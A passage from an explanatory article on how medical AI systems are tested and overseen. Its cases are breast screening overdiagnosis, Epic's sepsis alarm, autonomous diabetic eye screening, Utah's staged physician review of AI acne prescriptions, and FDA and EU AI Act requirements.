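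It also doesn't show how many of the extra cancers needed treatment. Overdiagnosis means finding a cancer that would never have caused trouble. AuntMinnie's *U.K. panel seeks to end confusion on breast screening* reports an older estimate that 19% of breast cancers diagnosed in women invited for screening were overdiagnosed. Doctors can't identify these women from a tissue sample, because their cancers are real.

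The question is still open because screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. In total, the AI group had 420 cancers and the standard group had 355. Some of the 65 extra cancers probably have undetected counterparts in the standard group that will turn up at later screenings. Others may be overdiagnosed. Both kinds count as successes in the trial's measure of sensitivity, 338 out of 420.

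The types of cancer found are fairly reassuring about overdiagnosis. The AI group had 21 more cancers still confined to the milk ducts, of which 12 were of the highest grade, and it had no more of the lowest grade. It also had 21 more invasive cancers of types with a poorer prognosis. A European expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, took the extra cancers as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. However, the largest increase in invasive cancers was in the lowest grade, with 100 in the AI group and 67 in the control group. Later screening rounds could help to settle the matter, because the women in the AI group should have fewer cancers later on if the AI mostly found them earlier.

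### A sepsis alarm that followed the doctors

In 2018, the American company Epic Systems released a model that warns hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. Researchers used the same measure for the chest X-ray networks, and guessing scores 0.5 on it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a 2021 University of Michigan study, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays. The model scored 0.63. It set off alarms for 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 7% of the patients with sepsis were flagged by the model and had not promptly received antibiotics from their doctors. A review that TechTarget describes found an average score of 0.65 across outside tests.

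The model's errors came largely from what Epic had trained it to predict. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from hospital bills and defined its start as the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, which they sometimes fail to do.

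It also used antibiotics as one of its inputs. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much its accuracy depended on what clinicians had already done, using 77,582 hospital stays:

| Predictions included | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| The whole hospital stay | 0.87 |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
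| Only those before clinicians ordered a relevant test or treatment as well | 0.47 |

Earlier predictions are based on less data, so any model would probably do somewhat worse on them. But a score of 0.47 is no better than guessing, at the point when a warning would be most useful.

### Would inspection have caught the fault sooner?

Inspecting the model could have exposed a problem before the first hospital used it. The original version was a fairly simple formula that added up weighted facts about the patient, much as Goldberg's did. A doctor who read the list of inputs could have asked why a warning meant to prompt antibiotics used antibiotic orders as an input. However, the formula was proprietary, so outsiders could not freely read it.

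The model's poor performance became clear only when someone measured the right results. Epic had tested the model too, but it scored respectably because the test and the model used the same definition of when sepsis began. Reading the formula would not have revealed how badly the model performed, because a model can use antibiotics as one clue among many and still give useful early warnings.

Doctors using the model were unlikely to notice the problem because, as Sánchez points out, they see alarms one patient at a time and can't judge a model's record across a hospital. The Michigan test used patients admitted up to October 2019, so a hospital that had planned such a test from the start could have had an answer well before 2021. The best safeguard would have combined the two approaches. Kamran and colleagues suspected that the model was copying doctors, so they knew which predictions to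 leave out of the count.

Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it at four American health systems and found scores of 0.82 to 0.92. When they counted only predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the scores were still 0.80 to 0.90. The new version combines many decision trees, so it is harder to follow by hand than the old formula, but it did better at every site.

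It still sets off 21 to 35 alarms for each case of sepsis that develops within 12 hours. Because the test's definition of sepsis required doctors to have ordered antibiotics and a laboratory culture, its count of missed cases excludes patients whose sepsis nobody treated. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original version.

An alarm with a weak score may still help patients. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, reported that emergency patients received antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital when staff could see Epic's warnings. Even an alarm that only repeats a doctor's suspicion might make the team act on it faster. Wong and colleagues did not study deaths, so the second version's effect on survival is unknown.

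### Eye screening without a doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and untreated damage can cause blindness. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a system that checks photographs for this damage. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any specialty. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* explains that "autonomous" means no physician reviews the images at the point of care. The system determines who should see a specialist, and its manufacturer accepts liability by contract.

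The evidence for that decision came from *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018), which enrolled 900 people with diabetes at primary care clinics. The system detected 87.2% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the rest. The trial compared the system's results with the verdicts of an expert reading centre, not with whether patients later lost their sight. But the experts had more information than the AI, because they saw wider photographs and a scan of the retina's layers.

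Later trials measured whether patients got the care they needed. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* describes a trial in which young people with diabetes received either an AI examination during a routine visit or a conventional referral. All of the AI group completed the examination, compared with 22% of those given a referral. In Rwanda, 51.5% of patients who received an immediate result from the AI attended a specialist appointment, compared with 39.6% of those who had to wait for a person to grade the images.

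Both benefits came from giving patients an answer while they were still in the clinic. The AI did not have to read images better than a specialist, or in the same way. The trials do not show how much sight these prompt answers saved, which would take years to measure.

### Utah's shrinking review

Utah is testing a way to hand over decisions gradually. On October 5, 2026, the state began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review, in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026), describes three stages of oversight:

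| Patients | What the physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before it takes effect |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews the decisions afterwards |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample |

The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin, which limits the damage from a mistake.

In the first stage, a physician can stop a bad prescription, but by the last, most patients depend on the AI's record instead. If an error has probability $p$ for each patient, the chance of seeing none among $n$ patients is $(1-p)^n$. A clean record in 100 patients is compatible with an error rate of about 3%, and a clean record in 500 with about 0.6%. Sampling is also slow to detect a new fault. If errors began to affect 1% of prescriptions and the physician checked 20 a week, each week's sample would have only an 18% chance of including one.

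These figures are accurate only if the physician recognises every error. After approving 90 sensible prescriptions, a physician may read the next ten less carefully, which is how automation bias usually arises. The reviews also compare the AI with a physician's judgment rather than with patient outcomes. For acne, the state could check outcomes cheaply by asking patients a few weeks later whether their skin had improved or reacted badly. At the hospital that uses CLR-voyance, clinicians still accept or edit each draft, much as in Utah's first stage.

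### What the law asks for

American law gives developers a reason to make their software's reasoning reviewable. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises clinicians does not count as a medical device and so needs no FDA authorisation. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on it. The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. The revised guidance recommends a plain-language account of the software's logic, the data behind it and the results of testing. The FDA also relaxed its approach to software that offers a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate.

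Software that doesn't meet the condition can still reach patients if its developer satisfies the FDA that it is safe and effective. Software that analyses medical images can't use the exemption, however clearly its reasons are explained. US law therefore provides one route based on reviewable reasons and another based largely on tested performance. Eye-screening software took the second route.

The first route has a weakness when the adviser is a language model, because a clinician who reads its explanation can check whether the reasons are sound, but not whether they are the ones that led to the advice.

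The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs outside assessment. Such a system must be transparent enough for the hospital to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Its instructions must state its accuracy, its limits and the known circumstances that could create risks. The people overseeing it must be able to override it and must be aware of automation bias. These rules do not require the system to reason as a physician does or to set out each step. A mammography system that produces a score with well-documented accuracy could probably comply.

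These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. Under the Act, they were originally due to start in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as August 2028.

### Where outcome trials are possible

Breast screening suits an outcome trial because the disease is fairly common, tissue samples can confirm it, and registers record most of the cases that screening misses. Even so, MASAI needed more than 100,000 women. Other diagnoses lack one or more of these advantages:

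| Task | Outcome a trial could count | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Treating acne | Skin after a few weeks | Few |
| Screening for diabetic eye disease | Completed referrals | Loss of sight takes years |
| Warning of sepsis | Deaths and days in hospital | Whether a patient had sepsis partly depends on what doctors did |
| Detecting a torn aorta | Missed cases and deaths | Very rare |
| Diagnosing endometriosis | Pain and daily functioning | Only surgery can confirm it |

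For torn aortas, a rough calculation shows the scale of the problem. Suppose an AI could halve the 16.3% of cases that emergency doctors missed in the Swedish study. For an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, a trial with two equal groups would need this many cases in each:

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

With $p_1 = 0.163$ and $p_2 = 0.082$, $n$ is about 250 per group, or 500 cases in total. At one case in every 6,400 emergency visits, finding that many would take about 3.2 million visits, five times as many as the Swedish researchers searched. A trial designed to detect a reduction in deaths would probably have to be larger.

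Researchers can test such a system more cheaply on stored records of confirmed cases, mixed with records of patients whose chest pain had other causes. That would measure how many tears the system catches and how many false alarms it raises, but not whether doctors act on the warning in time.

Endometriosis is common, but researchers running a trial would seldom find out which patients had it. They could still randomly assign patients to care with or without an AI and ask about their pain a year later. If the patients whose care included the AI had less pain, that would justify using it, even though nobody would know how often its diagnoses were right.
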